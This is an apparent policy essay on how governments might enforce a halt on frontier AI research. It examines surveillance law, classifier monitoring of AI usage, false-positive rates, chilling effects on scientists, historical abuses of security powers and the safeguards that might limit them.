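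Searching for unknown targets is the most intrusive measure because it starts without a suspect. In its mildest form, an agency reads what people publish, as nuclear inspectors already do with scientific papers. If the agency found nothing there, it would have to look for patterns in the private messages of people it had no reason to suspect. Scher also mentions sting operations, in which officials pose as recruiters for a secret project. The officials don't read anyone's correspondence, but stings lead researchers to distrust job offers and one another.

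### What American law allows now

American investigators need an order under the Wiretap Act of 1968 to intercept a suspect's messages in an ordinary criminal case. A judge must find probable cause that the person is committing one of the crimes listed in the statute, and must also find that normal investigative methods have failed or are unlikely to work. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the judge can extend it. Congress would have to add restricted AI research to the list of crimes before a judge could issue an order to investigate it.

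Intelligence agencies work under a separate law, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. To target someone in the United States, the government must generally persuade a special court that the person is probably a foreign power or its agent. The court cannot conclude this about an American based solely on speech protected by the First Amendment. Someone secretly working for another country's AI programme might qualify, but a graduate student would not qualify just for having an unregistered computer.

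The rules have been looser for foreigners abroad. Section 702 of FISA, added in 2008, allowed agencies to collect their messages from American communications companies without a court order for each target. Instead, the FISA court approved general procedures once a year. Many foreign AI researchers use American email and cloud services, so a secret project abroad would be a natural target.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that existing authorisations run until their own expiry dates, and that the court reportedly approved a one-year authorisation in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives that authorisation's last day as 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally need an order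 based on probable cause for each target.

Supporters of the programme want Congress to restore it before then, and *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach the restoration to the annual defence bill. Whether the programme would be restored was still undecided in early December, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). In June, two Senate committee chairs had urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

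The programme had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, a fifth more than the year before, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. The government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on material the programme collects, McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*.

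Agencies may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect what Americans write to the targets. Much AI research crosses borders. If an agency targeted a professor in Toronto, it would also collect the emails that co-authors in Boston sent to the professor. The FBI can then search the collected messages for an American's name or address without a warrant. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a government summary, puts such searches at 119,383 in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. ODNI attributes the drop largely to tighter controls. Goitein (2026), a critic of the programme, told Congress that the true figure may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches.

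Courts disagree about whether these searches need a warrant. A federal trial court ruled in 2025 that they do, unless an exception applies. It was the first court to reach that conclusion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*, and the case is on appeal. *Section 702*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that no warrant is needed. It compares the searches to FBI agents reading a suspect's tax return, which the government already holds lawfully, and notes that the surveillance court has ruled four times that a search is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. But people know they are sending their tax returns to the government, which weakens the analogy.

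Congress could extend this surveillance to AI research without creating a new program. In 2024 it passed a law that widened the definition of foreign intelligence to include international drug trafficking, and a year later the court approved collection for that purpose. The law also widened the range of American companies that must assist. A similar amendment could add restricted AI research to the definition, although the government could probably already treat a hostile state's secret AI project as a matter of national security.

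### Reading what people ask AI systems

Scher also proposes monitoring inference, the running of a finished AI model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Software classifiers would examine all user requests, model answers and tool use on monitored chips. A person would review them only when the classifiers flagged possible restricted research. Many AI companies already scan for forbidden uses, such as help with biological weapons, and Scher sees little difficulty in adding AI research to their lists.

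As AI takes over more of the research, monitoring AI models could uncover restricted work that surveillance of researchers would miss. A scientist who used to discuss an idea with three colleagues may now discuss it with a model, which then runs the experiments.

Scher claims that monitoring AI systems raises fewer objections than monitoring people. This is convincing when an AI system works alone, because few people think a model has a right to private correspondence, and reading its experiment logs is much like inspecting equipment.

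The claim is much weaker for conversations, because the record contains what a person wrote. People ask AI systems about illnesses, divorces and legal trouble, often more frankly than they would ask a friend. A plan to watch a few thousand specialists would expand to scanning the questions of everyone who uses the technology. In July 2025 OpenAI said ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion requests a day. If a classifier wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would produce 250,000 false alarms a day from that service alone. Reading these innocent people's conversations, at five minutes each, would occupy about 2,600 reviewers working full shifts every day.

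Compulsory scanning would also raise Fourth Amendment questions, because a company that scans on government orders may be acting for the government. American law on images of child sexual abuse avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find while expressly not requiring them to look. A halt could hardly depend on voluntary scanning, since inspectors would need to know that every company was doing it.

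Scher thinks it would be very difficult to prove to outside inspectors that monitoring was comprehensive. An American company might have to show Chinese inspectors evidence drawn from Americans' conversations, and Chinese companies might have to do the same for American inspectors. Running a model also takes relatively few chips, so Scher concludes that monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. These would include machines that hospitals, law firms and universities run themselves to keep their data private.

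A narrower rule could preserve much of the advantage by letting inspectors examine only long automated jobs, in which AI systems write code and run experiments for hours. Restricted research would probably need such jobs. Inspectors would not read ordinary conversations, such as a question about a rash. Even then, monitoring AI would replace surveillance of researchers only if governments gave up the older powers when they gained the new one.

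### How many innocent people a search would flag

Violators would probably be rare, and even an accurate test for something rare produces mostly false alarms. Suppose that 70 of the 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences are secretly doing prohibited research, and that a monitoring system catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 63 violators and about 699 innocent people, so only about 8% of those flagged would be guilty.

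The next table applies the same error rates to groups of different sizes. The rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured how accurately any system detects restricted AI research. The second check in the last column has the same error rates and examines only people the first check flagged.

| People monitored | Violators among them | Violators flagged | Innocent people flagged | Guilty share of those flagged | Guilty share after a second, independent check |
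|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 company researchers | 5 | 4 or 5 | 50 | 8% | 89% |
| 70,000 conference attendees | 70 | 63 | 699 | 8% | 89% |
| 47 million programmers | 70 | 63 | 470,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

Monitoring the smaller group of researchers does not by itself make a flag more reliable, but the system would flag only 50 innocent people, and investigators could interview them without much disruption. A flag becomes more reliable if violators are concentrated in the group. If 20 of the 70 violators worked at the leading companies, the system would flag 18 of them and the 50 innocent people, so about a quarter of those flagged would be guilty.

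A second check would clear all but seven of the 699 innocent conference attendees who were flagged, but it would also miss six more violators. This works only if the two checks make mistakes for different reasons. A researcher who makes medical models cheaper to train will write many messages that look suspicious, and a human analyst who reads them may make the same mistake as the software. If the second check cleared only half of the innocent people, about 350 would remain, and just 14% of those still flagged would be guilty. A better second check would use different evidence, such as records of what the person's computers had been doing.

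Repeated monitoring produces more false alarms. If a system scanned everyone once a month and its errors were random, an innocent person would have an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Among 70,000 innocent people, nearly 8,000 would be wrongly flagged at least once.

In 2015 the FBI arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, at gunpoint. Prosecutors alleged that his emails to colleagues in China shared the design of a restricted device called a pocket heater. They dropped the charges four months later, after experts, including one of the heater's inventors, explained that the emails were about something else. The investigators had misunderstood the physics in his messages. Officials reading messages about AI training would face the same difficulty, since permitted and prohibited methods can look alike even to specialists.

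### What people give up when they fear investigation

People who are never flagged may also change their behaviour. In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the NSA was collecting. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared monthly views of 48 English-language Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as car bombs and the Taliban, from January 2012 to August 2014. After the disclosures, views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the measure, and a rising trend became a falling one. Comparison groups of articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar drop.

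The study counted page views and did not follow individuals, so it could not show who stopped reading or why. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news. Still, the result suggests that people avoid a subject even when reading an encyclopedia article about it is lawful and carries almost no risk.

The closest evidence about scientists comes from the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department launched in November 2018 to combat Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that the initiative openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and charged two dozen. Most of the academic cases concerned failure to disclose links with Chinese institutions on grant applications, rather than espionage.

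The cases had mixed outcomes. Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist, was convicted in 2021 of lying about Chinese funding and of tax offences. Song Guo Zheng, a medical researcher in Ohio, pleaded guilty to lying on grant applications and received 37 months in prison. But a judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer in Tennessee, and an appeals court overturned the last remaining conviction of Feng Tao, a chemist in Kansas. Prosecutors charged Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2021 and dropped the case a year later, by which time his research group had dispersed. Thorp (2022), in *The China Initiative must end*, found little evidence that the illegal activity uncovered justified the initiative, and little or no evidence that trade secrets had gone to China.

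The department ended the programme in February 2022, at least in name. In 2025 members of Congress reintroduced a bill to create a similar "CCP Initiative", and the House Appropriations Committee called for bringing back the original. No law appears to have done either.

Xie's team surveyed scientists of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022 and received 1,304 responses. Of the respondents, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more, and 84% of those avoiding grants gave fear of legal liability for mistakes on forms as a reason. Clear rules and leniency for honest errors might therefore have prevented some of the harm.

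These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. There was no list of such scientists to sample at random, and Xie and colleagues warn that people who felt strongly may have been more likely to answer. Government investigations were also not the only source of fear. Among respondents who felt unsafe, 67% gave them as a reason and 65% gave anti-Asian violence.

Publication and funding records avoid some of these problems. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examines separate investigations into undisclosed foreign ties, which NIH began in 2018. An earlier version analysed the records of more than 113,000 scientists from 2015 to 2021. Those who had worked with colleagues in China became less productive than those who had worked with colleagues in other countries, especially when the measure took account of citations. SCCEI's *What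 Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford summary of the research, adds that scientists told interviewers they were reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese partners.

*Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) matched 6,926 US-based scientists who had published with Chinese colleagues to 13,685 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries. After 2018, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year than the others and moved further from their usual subjects. By the end of 2021, 8% of them had stopped publishing, compared with 5% of the others.

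The pandemic weakens the evidence from both studies because it began soon after the investigations and closed China's borders for longer than most, which would have hurt work with Chinese partners anyway. The funding gap could also partly reflect scientists' reluctance to apply. Even so, the pattern matches what scientists reported. According to *Pandora's Box*, the director of NIH acknowledged in 2024 that the agency's actions had created a difficult climate for Asian researchers.

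Some chilling effect would help enforce a halt, since governments would want researchers to leave prohibited subjects and avoid doubtful ones. But the China Initiative frightened people because of their origins and contacts as well as their research subjects. If monitoring under a halt did the same, it would affect much of the field. MacroPolo, a think tank, estimated that about 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China.

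Some researchers might leave the country if their communications were monitored. Xie and colleagues used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to show that scientists of Chinese origin were already returning to China in growing numbers before 2018, and that the trend then accelerated in most fields. Song-Chun Zhu, a prominent computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, returned during those years and now leads an AI institute at Peking University. If China had joined a treaty halting research, the ban would still apply to researchers who moved there, but not to those who moved to a country outside the treaty.

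## How could these powers be used for political control, and what could prevent it?

A government that can review, license, classify and monitor AI research can also use those powers against people who pose no threat to a research halt. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, bad actors could use the mechanisms he catalogues for political repression, suppression of legitimate research and excessive surveillance. Well-meaning officials could also damage unrestricted research by applying the rules badly. He thinks whistleblower channels carry little of this risk, while some other mechanisms would need to be implemented extremely carefully. He leaves the design of the safeguards to future work.

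Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their draft treaty, including the tracking of researchers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous. In their view, whoever builds an obedient superintelligence might gain unrivalled power, and without a treaty the builder would probably be a private company controlled by one to ten people. This is a reason for a halt, but the halt would still need good safeguards. The argument also assumes that the halt works. A government that used the treaty against its critics while secretly continuing its own research would create both dangers.

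### How officials could misuse the rules

Officials can widen a category that the law leaves vague. The draft treaty restricts work that would "materially advance toward ASI", and its Research Controls division may modify that definition as conditions change. The Director-General, who runs the treaty's technical body, can change it immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, approves it. There is good reason to allow quick changes, since a sudden advance could spread within days. But 30 days is long enough to keep papers out of a conference, and the article does not forbid the Director-General from issuing the same change again. If national law followed the treaty's definition automatically, a lawful project could become a crime within a day.

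Vague rules do more harm when the penalties are harsh. The draft requires penalties that are proportionate and that deter, and its commentary says they "may need to be severe", citing treason as a disclosure crime that governments sometimes punish more heavily. A footnote suggests exploring whether crimes against humanity could cover a researcher who deliberately seeks to develop superintelligence. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds its training limits without authorisation has that aim. A prosecutor could combine the two and argue that a student whose training run went slightly over the limit had committed a crime against humanity. American courts would probably reject the presumption in a criminal trial, because the prosecution has to prove intent, but courts in other countries might accept it.

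Officials could also use their discretion over individual researchers for political control. Under Scher's definition, a researcher can count as high-risk because of expertise and resources alone. That could lead to interviews, monitoring software and perhaps a polygraph test, and the catalogue includes no procedure for contesting the label.

Secrecy would make such decisions hard to challenge. Scher and colleagues suggest that the Research Controls division might adapt the intelligence agencies' "third party rule", which bars anyone from passing on shared information without the supplying agency's permission. The ban can extend to oversight bodies. If Chinese intelligence accused a researcher in Boston, American officials might act on the accusation and then be unable to show it to a congressional committee.

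Officials can abuse even a clear, public rule by enforcing it selectively. The draft allows lighter monitoring of data centres that matter for national security, with less physical access for foreign inspectors, and acknowledges that this could look unfair. Within a country, a broad ban would leave many machine-learning researchers with work in their files that might break it. Prosecutors could then choose whom to pursue, much as they did under the China Initiative, when they brought criminal cases over incomplete grant forms.

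### Two reviews of John Bolton's book

John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser until September 2019, had agreed when he took the job to submit later writings for review. On 30 December 2019 he sent the National Security Council a memoir that was highly critical of Trump. Ellen Knight, the career official in charge of reviews, worked through it with him for months and asked for many changes. On 27 April 2020 she told him that the manuscript no longer contained classified information, but he never received a letter clearing it.

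In May a political appointee, Michael Ellis, began a second review at the request of Bolton's successor and concluded that classified passages remained. On 15 June Trump told reporters, "I will consider every conversation with me as president highly classified." The government sued the next day, a week before the book was due out. Judge Royce Lamberth refused to block the book because hundreds of thousands of copies had already shipped, but he thought that Bolton had probably exposed secrets and had gambled by not waiting for written clearance.

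Knight's lawyer and the government disagreed about why two reviewers had reached opposite conclusions about the same book. In a September 2020 letter to the court, the lawyer said that political appointees had taken over the process and that government lawyers had pressed Knight to sign a statement supporting the lawsuit, which she refused to do. The lawyer also said she had been told not to answer when Bolton's lawyer asked for a quick review of the chapter on Ukraine, which bore on Trump's impeachment trial in January 2020. The government maintained that it was protecting real secrets. The Justice Department dropped the suit in June 2021, under President Biden, so no court decided which reviewer was right. In October 2025 a grand jury indicted Bolton in a separate case, over notes he had allegedly sent to relatives, and he pleaded not guilty.

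Five other former officials had challenged the review system itself in 2019. In *Edgar v. Haines*, they argued that the rules of four defence and intelligence agencies were vague, set no firm deadlines and let reviewers favour some authors over others. One of them, the former Navy investigator Mark Fallon, had written a book against torture. Reviewers took more than seven months to return it and made 113 cuts. A federal appeals court ruled against the five in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

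The appeals court relied on *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's profits from a book because he had signed an agreement to submit his writing for review and published without doing so. The government did not claim that the book revealed any secrets. These precedents concern government employees, but officials enforcing a halt might try to extend them by making everyone who uses a large computing cluster sign a similar agreement. Researchers who signed could lose much of the protection that *Freedman* gives people facing a censor.

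### Oppenheimer's clearance

Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, and later chaired the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1949 the advisers recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Lewis Strauss, who strongly favoured the weapon, became the commission's chairman in 1953. That autumn a former congressional aide alleged that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, and in December the government suspended his clearance.

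Most of the charges against Oppenheimer concerned old ties to Communists, which officials had largely known about when they cleared him in 1947. One concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member board heard some 40 witnesses over nearly four weeks and found him loyal, but still voted two to one against clearing him. The Atomic Energy Commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954. His consulting contract, and the clearance that went with it, would have expired the next day anyway. The decision therefore protected few secrets, but it ended his influence on nuclear policy and warned other scientists that they might be punished for dissent.

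Historians have documented how unfair the hearing was. The FBI tapped Oppenheimer's telephone and passed Strauss reports of his conversations with his lawyers. The board studied FBI files that the defence could not see. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision because the commission's process was flawed and broke the commission's own rules.

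It is less clear that a fair board would have cleared Oppenheimer. He admitted that he had lied to security officers in 1943 about an attempt to obtain information for the Soviet Union, and historians still disagree about whether he had secretly belonged to the Communist Party. A licensing officer would typically find similar ambiguity in the records of AI researchers. Many senior researchers have foreign co-authors, shares in a laboratory or an old remark they regret, and an official who wanted to deny them a licence could cite any of these.

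### The Novosibirsk treason cases

In 2022 and 2023 the FSB, Russia's security service, arrested Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev, three specialists in hypersonic flight from the same institute in Novosibirsk. Shiplyuk was its director. President Putin often boasts of Russia's hypersonic missiles, which travel at more than five times the speed of sound. In 2024 closed courts convicted Maslov and Shiplyuk of treason, sentencing Maslov to 14 years and Shiplyuk to 15.

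After Zvegintsev's arrest, colleagues wrote in an open letter that the three men had given talks, published in international journals and joined international projects. They added that the institute's expert commission had repeatedly checked the men's material for restricted information and found none. Shiplyuk reportedly said that the information he was accused of revealing at a conference in China was freely available online.

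The reports that the material had been cleared are credible because they come from people who knew how the institute vetted its papers and took a risk by speaking. They are not proof, because the evidence is secret and outsiders cannot tell whether the commission had checked the same material that the prosecutors used. The commission's approval also did not bind the FSB, whose own experts could review an old talk years later and call it a secret.

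A clearance that another official can later reject is worse for researchers than no clearance, because it encourages them to disclose work that the state can then punish them for disclosing. The draft treaty would let AI researchers ask the Research Controls division where the boundary lies. Unless the division's answer is binding, they would be in much the same position as the scientists in Novosibirsk.

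### Travel by Chinese AI researchers

The most recent case involves AI directly. On 31 July 2026 the Chinese government announced a regulation on leaving and entering the country, which took effect on 15 September. It is partly meant to safeguard "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to the official notice, *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026). Under Article 4, the authorities may stop citizens from leaving if those citizens have broken rules on exporting or importing technology in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Under another provision, people who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security could be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after they return, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

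The text of the regulation is public, but the reports of limits on AI staff come from unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported that leading AI specialists at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have faced travel restrictions since early 2026. According to a Ukrainian summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), Bloomberg added on 28 September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need permission for even a short trip abroad, and that officials plan to lengthen the list. A Taiwanese account, 黃's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), notes that the measures are not a total ban and that outsiders don't know whether they cover every restricted specialist's family.

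China's immigration authority said the regulation would not affect normal tourism, study or business, according to the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). A police-university professor quoted in the article stressed that Article 4 requires both a violation and a possible danger to security. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that the security grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn their scope only from actual cases.

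Even if the officials are right about Article 4, it does not explain what Bloomberg reported, because an executive's child has not violated an export rule. If the reports are accurate, officials must be either disregarding Article 4's conditions or using another power, perhaps the older travel limits on state-company executives and scientists in sensitive fields.

Global Times also points out that the United States can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad are likely to cause serious damage to national security. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the revocation of a former CIA officer's passport on similar grounds. But he had published the names of American agents, and he could at least argue his case before independent judges.

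China apparently aims to keep its technology away from the United States. A government could easily justify the same controls as enforcement of a halt, and they could also defeat one of the draft treaty's better protections, the offer of asylum to whistleblowers and their families. A researcher in Beijing whose children need official permission to travel could hardly use that offer.

### Who would gain from controlling AI research

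The governments in charge of a halt would have the most to gain. Under the draft, the United States and China would appoint the Director-General, could veto the technical body's decisions and would receive all its information unfiltered. Their armed forces and intelligence agencies could negotiate lighter inspections. Either government could enforce the limits strictly on universities and start-ups while keeping its own laboratories' discoveries for itself.

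Established AI companies could also gain from a halt, although it would end their most ambitious research. They could keep selling their existing models, some of which probably took more than 100 times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow for any new model. No new competitor could legally use that much computation to catch up. The companies would therefore want strict enforcement against everyone else, and an agency that needed expert reviewers would have to hire many of them from these companies.

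Officials might also want to silence critics of their AI policy. Governments use AI for surveillance and censorship, and people ask it about politics, so research that exposes a model's bias can embarrass whoever relies on that model. Criticism of the halt would be especially vulnerable to suppression, because the draft restricts research that would undermine verification, and showing that inspectors are easy to fool arguably does that. Researchers could therefore be breaking the law by producing the most useful evidence that a halt was failing. A government could reduce this problem by letting researchers report such weaknesses to an independent auditor and then publish the finding without the method.

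Some critics will break the rules, and an agency has to be able to prosecute a critic who trains an illegal model. A fair test is whether the agency would have done the same to a supporter of the halt who broke the same rule.

### What each safeguard would have stopped

The table gives rough judgements about whether each safeguard would have prevented the alleged abuse.

| Safeguard | Bolton | Oppenheimer | Russian scientists | Chinese travel limits |
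|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definitions in statute | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Independent judges | Partly | Probably | Probably | Probably |
| Reasons and appeal | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Published statistics | No | No | No | Partly |
| Expiry dates | No | No | No | No |
| Licensing body separate from police and political leaders | Probably | Probably | Partly | Partly |
| Foreign inspectors | No | No | No | Partly |

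A narrower definition of classified information would not have settled the dispute over Bolton's book, because both reviewers were supposed to apply the same standard. A fixed list of disqualifying facts would have helped Oppenheimer, since it would not have included advising against a weapon, though it might have included lying to security officers. In Russia, a precise law would have helped only if judges were willing to enforce it. China's Article 4 is already fairly specific, and the reported restrictions go well beyond it. For AI, the most useful rule would be that only a legislature can create a new crime. The Director-General could still move the boundary in an emergency, but nobody could go to prison for crossing the new boundary until lawmakers had adopted it.

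Independent judges are the most widely useful safeguard, although they need a law that lets them intervene. Judge Lamberth allowed Bolton's book to appear mainly because it was too late to stop it. In 1954, a court could have told the Atomic Energy Commission to follow its own rules in Oppenheimer's case. Yet in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that a federal review board could not second-guess the denial of a clearance, and courts have been reluctant to do so since. Oppenheimer might therefore fare little better today. A legislature that wanted judges to protect AI researchers would have to say so explicitly, and should avoid calling a licence a clearance, because judges might then be equally reluctant to intervene. A trial offers little protection in Russia, where courts acquit fewer than one defendant in 100.

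Oppenheimer received written charges, a lawyer, a long hearing and an appeal. These protections failed because Strauss had helped choose the board and then voted on the appeal. An appeal has to go to someone the accuser doesn't control. The simpler protections Bolton needed were a deadline and a rule that a completed review is final. In Russia, a law making written clearance a full defence, unless the author had deceived the reviewers, might have protected the scientists if the courts had honoured it. A Chinese executive given written reasons for a refused trip would at least know which power the officials were using.

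An AI agency could publish the number of its refusals, investigations and prosecutions each year, broken down by nationality and type of employer. Such statistics rarely help an individual, but they can expose selective enforcement. The public learned how sharply British refusals of Chinese scientists had risen only because a newspaper obtained the figures. If China published the number of AI staff who need permission to travel, it could settle its dispute with Bloomberg.

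Keeping the police and politicians out of decisions about researchers would have changed both American cases. A review office outside the White House would probably have let Knight's judgement stand, and a law could have denied Strauss the FBI wiretaps he used. The draft treaty instead gives a single national agency the jobs of advising researchers, punishing them and receiving reports of accidental discoveries. Anyone who reported such a discovery would be admitting it to the agency that imposes penalties, so a separate office should take the reports.

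Foreign inspectors would be good at noticing that a government had exempted its own laboratories, since their countries would have strong reason to complain. They would have much less reason to care about a critic who had lost a licence. Under the draft, only member states can start a dispute, so the critic could not complain directly. The European Convention on Human Rights lets individuals take a government to an international court, but the United States and China have not accepted even the weaker complaints procedure attached to the ICCPR. In Russia, contact with foreigners was part of the three men's alleged crime, so inspectors who asked about them might have made their position worse.

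The draft's whistleblower protection has a similar gap. It covers people who report treaty violations or other serious risks of human extinction. Somebody in Knight's position, who reported that politicians had interfered with a review, would not clearly qualify.

### Whether safeguards would last for decades

An expiry date is meant to end powers that have outlived their purpose. It would not have changed any of the four cases, because each happened while the government still wanted the power. The draft treaty would last indefinitely, with a conference every three years to review how it was working. Other countries could recommend changes, but the Executive Council could ignore them, and any amendment would need the agreement of both the United States and China.

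American emergency powers show that a renewal requirement can achieve little. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends an emergency after one year unless the president renews it, and requires each house of Congress to consider every six months whether to end it. Congress has mostly ignored that duty. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it annually for more than 45 years.

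Congress also lost its easiest way to end an emergency. The 1976 law let majorities in both houses do so without the president's consent, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that this kind of congressional veto is unconstitutional. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued. Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, with President Biden's signature.

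Governments sometimes keep a power after the law behind it expires. The statute behind American export controls lapsed in 1994, and for most of the next 24 years presidents kept the rules in force by declaring an emergency. The encryption rules that Daniel Bernstein fought in court came to depend on that emergency. Surveillance under Section 702 has also continued since the law expired in June 2026, under an earlier court authorisation.

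Expiry dates work when the public has turned against a power. The law that the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk was due to expire in June 2015, two years after Edward Snowden exposed the programme. Its defenders needed a new vote to keep it and could not win one, and Congress ended bulk collection. Without the deadline, they could have waited. But Snowden had to reveal the programme first, so an expiry date is much less useful if the public does not know how officials are using the power.

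Governments can also disable a safeguard without repealing it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines surveillance programmes, leaving it without the quorum it needs for most official business. Over a 30-year halt, even a small risk of this kind adds up. If a safeguard has a 90% chance of surviving each three-yearly review, it has about a 35% chance of surviving all ten, or 82% if its chance at each review is 98%.

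The safeguards most likely to last are those that don't depend on anyone's continued enthusiasm, such as a numerical definition in a statute or judges whom the government cannot dismiss. An expiry date is one of these only if the power ends unless a legislature votes to keep it. Supporters of a halt might reasonably fear that one deadlocked vote would then end the halt itself. Governments could avoid this by making the limits on computing permanent and putting an expiry date only on the powers over researchers. If those powers lapsed for three months while training efficiency kept tripling each year, efficiency would rise by about a third, and the computing limits could still work. They might not work after a sudden large advance published during those months, and no later vote could make that advance secret again.

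## Can AI research be restricted without mass surveillance?

Safeguards can limit abuse only if a government can enforce a halt with limited powers, and some critics doubt that it can. In November 2026 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told a New York conference that the largest training runs should be paused indefinitely. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, replied that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Belrose (2023) had already argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny too much.

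Hendrycks was talking about training runs that fill large data centres. The objection is stronger against a ban on research, and it has four steps:

1. Useful research on algorithms needs little equipment.
2. Many people could do it.
3. Only pervasive monitoring would find all of them.
4. A ban that lasts for decades must find all of them, because one success can spread everywhere.

### A bomb made of glass and metal

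As an extreme version of this problem, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagined in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government that learned of this might ban nuclear physics outside secure laboratories and close the university departments. The dismissed physicists would wonder what the secret was, and some would work it out. A few of those would tell friends or publish it, and scientists abroad would discover it independently.

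Once the recipe was public, the threat of punishment would not be enough, because a few people would use the bomb even if they were certain to be caught. The police would have to stop every attempt in advance. Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone wears around the neck. Software interprets the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. Monitoring everyone in the world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of global economic output. Bostrom does not recommend the system. He warns that it could protect despots from rebellion, and he does not say whether its benefits would outweigh its dangers.

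AI research fits this story only partly. A better training method harms nobody until someone uses it to train a powerful model, and for now that takes a large data centre, so governments have a second chance to intervene. Bostrom also accepts that narrower measures can partly protect against particular dangers. His examples from biology include background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make all synthetic DNA.

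### Why a government might not have to find everyone

Small experiments need little equipment, but testing the results at scale takes many more chips. Scher points out that a secret group would be tempted to run its experiments on hidden machines and the final training on large registered ones, where inspectors could notice an unfamiliar method. It is uncertain how much this helps, because nobody has publicly established how much a shortage of computing power holds back frontier research.

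Probably only tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier of AI research. An agency could identify most of them without searching the whole population, although it might miss a newcomer with an original approach.

Most of these people would probably obey the law. Scher speculates that a ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, assuming credible enforcement and a stigma against breaking the law. If 30,000 people now do this work, between 300 and 3,000 would remain. That may still be too many to be safe, since many in the field believe that only hundreds of people are critical to developing frontier models. The estimate is reassuring only if the people who continue are scattered, badly equipped or less able than those who stop.

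America's ban on alcohol in the 1920s was less effective than Scher's estimate. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991 that drinking fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60 or 70% over the next several years. Research should be easier to suppress than drinking, because most researchers depend on an employer's salary and machines and want credit for their findings. But a halt to research would have to prevent a similar recovery for much longer than Prohibition lasted.

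Harsher sentences may not help much. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence and imprison violators for 20 years, according to a social media post quoted in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). Marcus, a cognitive scientist who wants a federal AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, thinks the bill goes too far. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, whose 2013 review Scher cites, found that the likelihood of being caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. Governments therefore need a way to detect violations, even if most people are inclined to comply.

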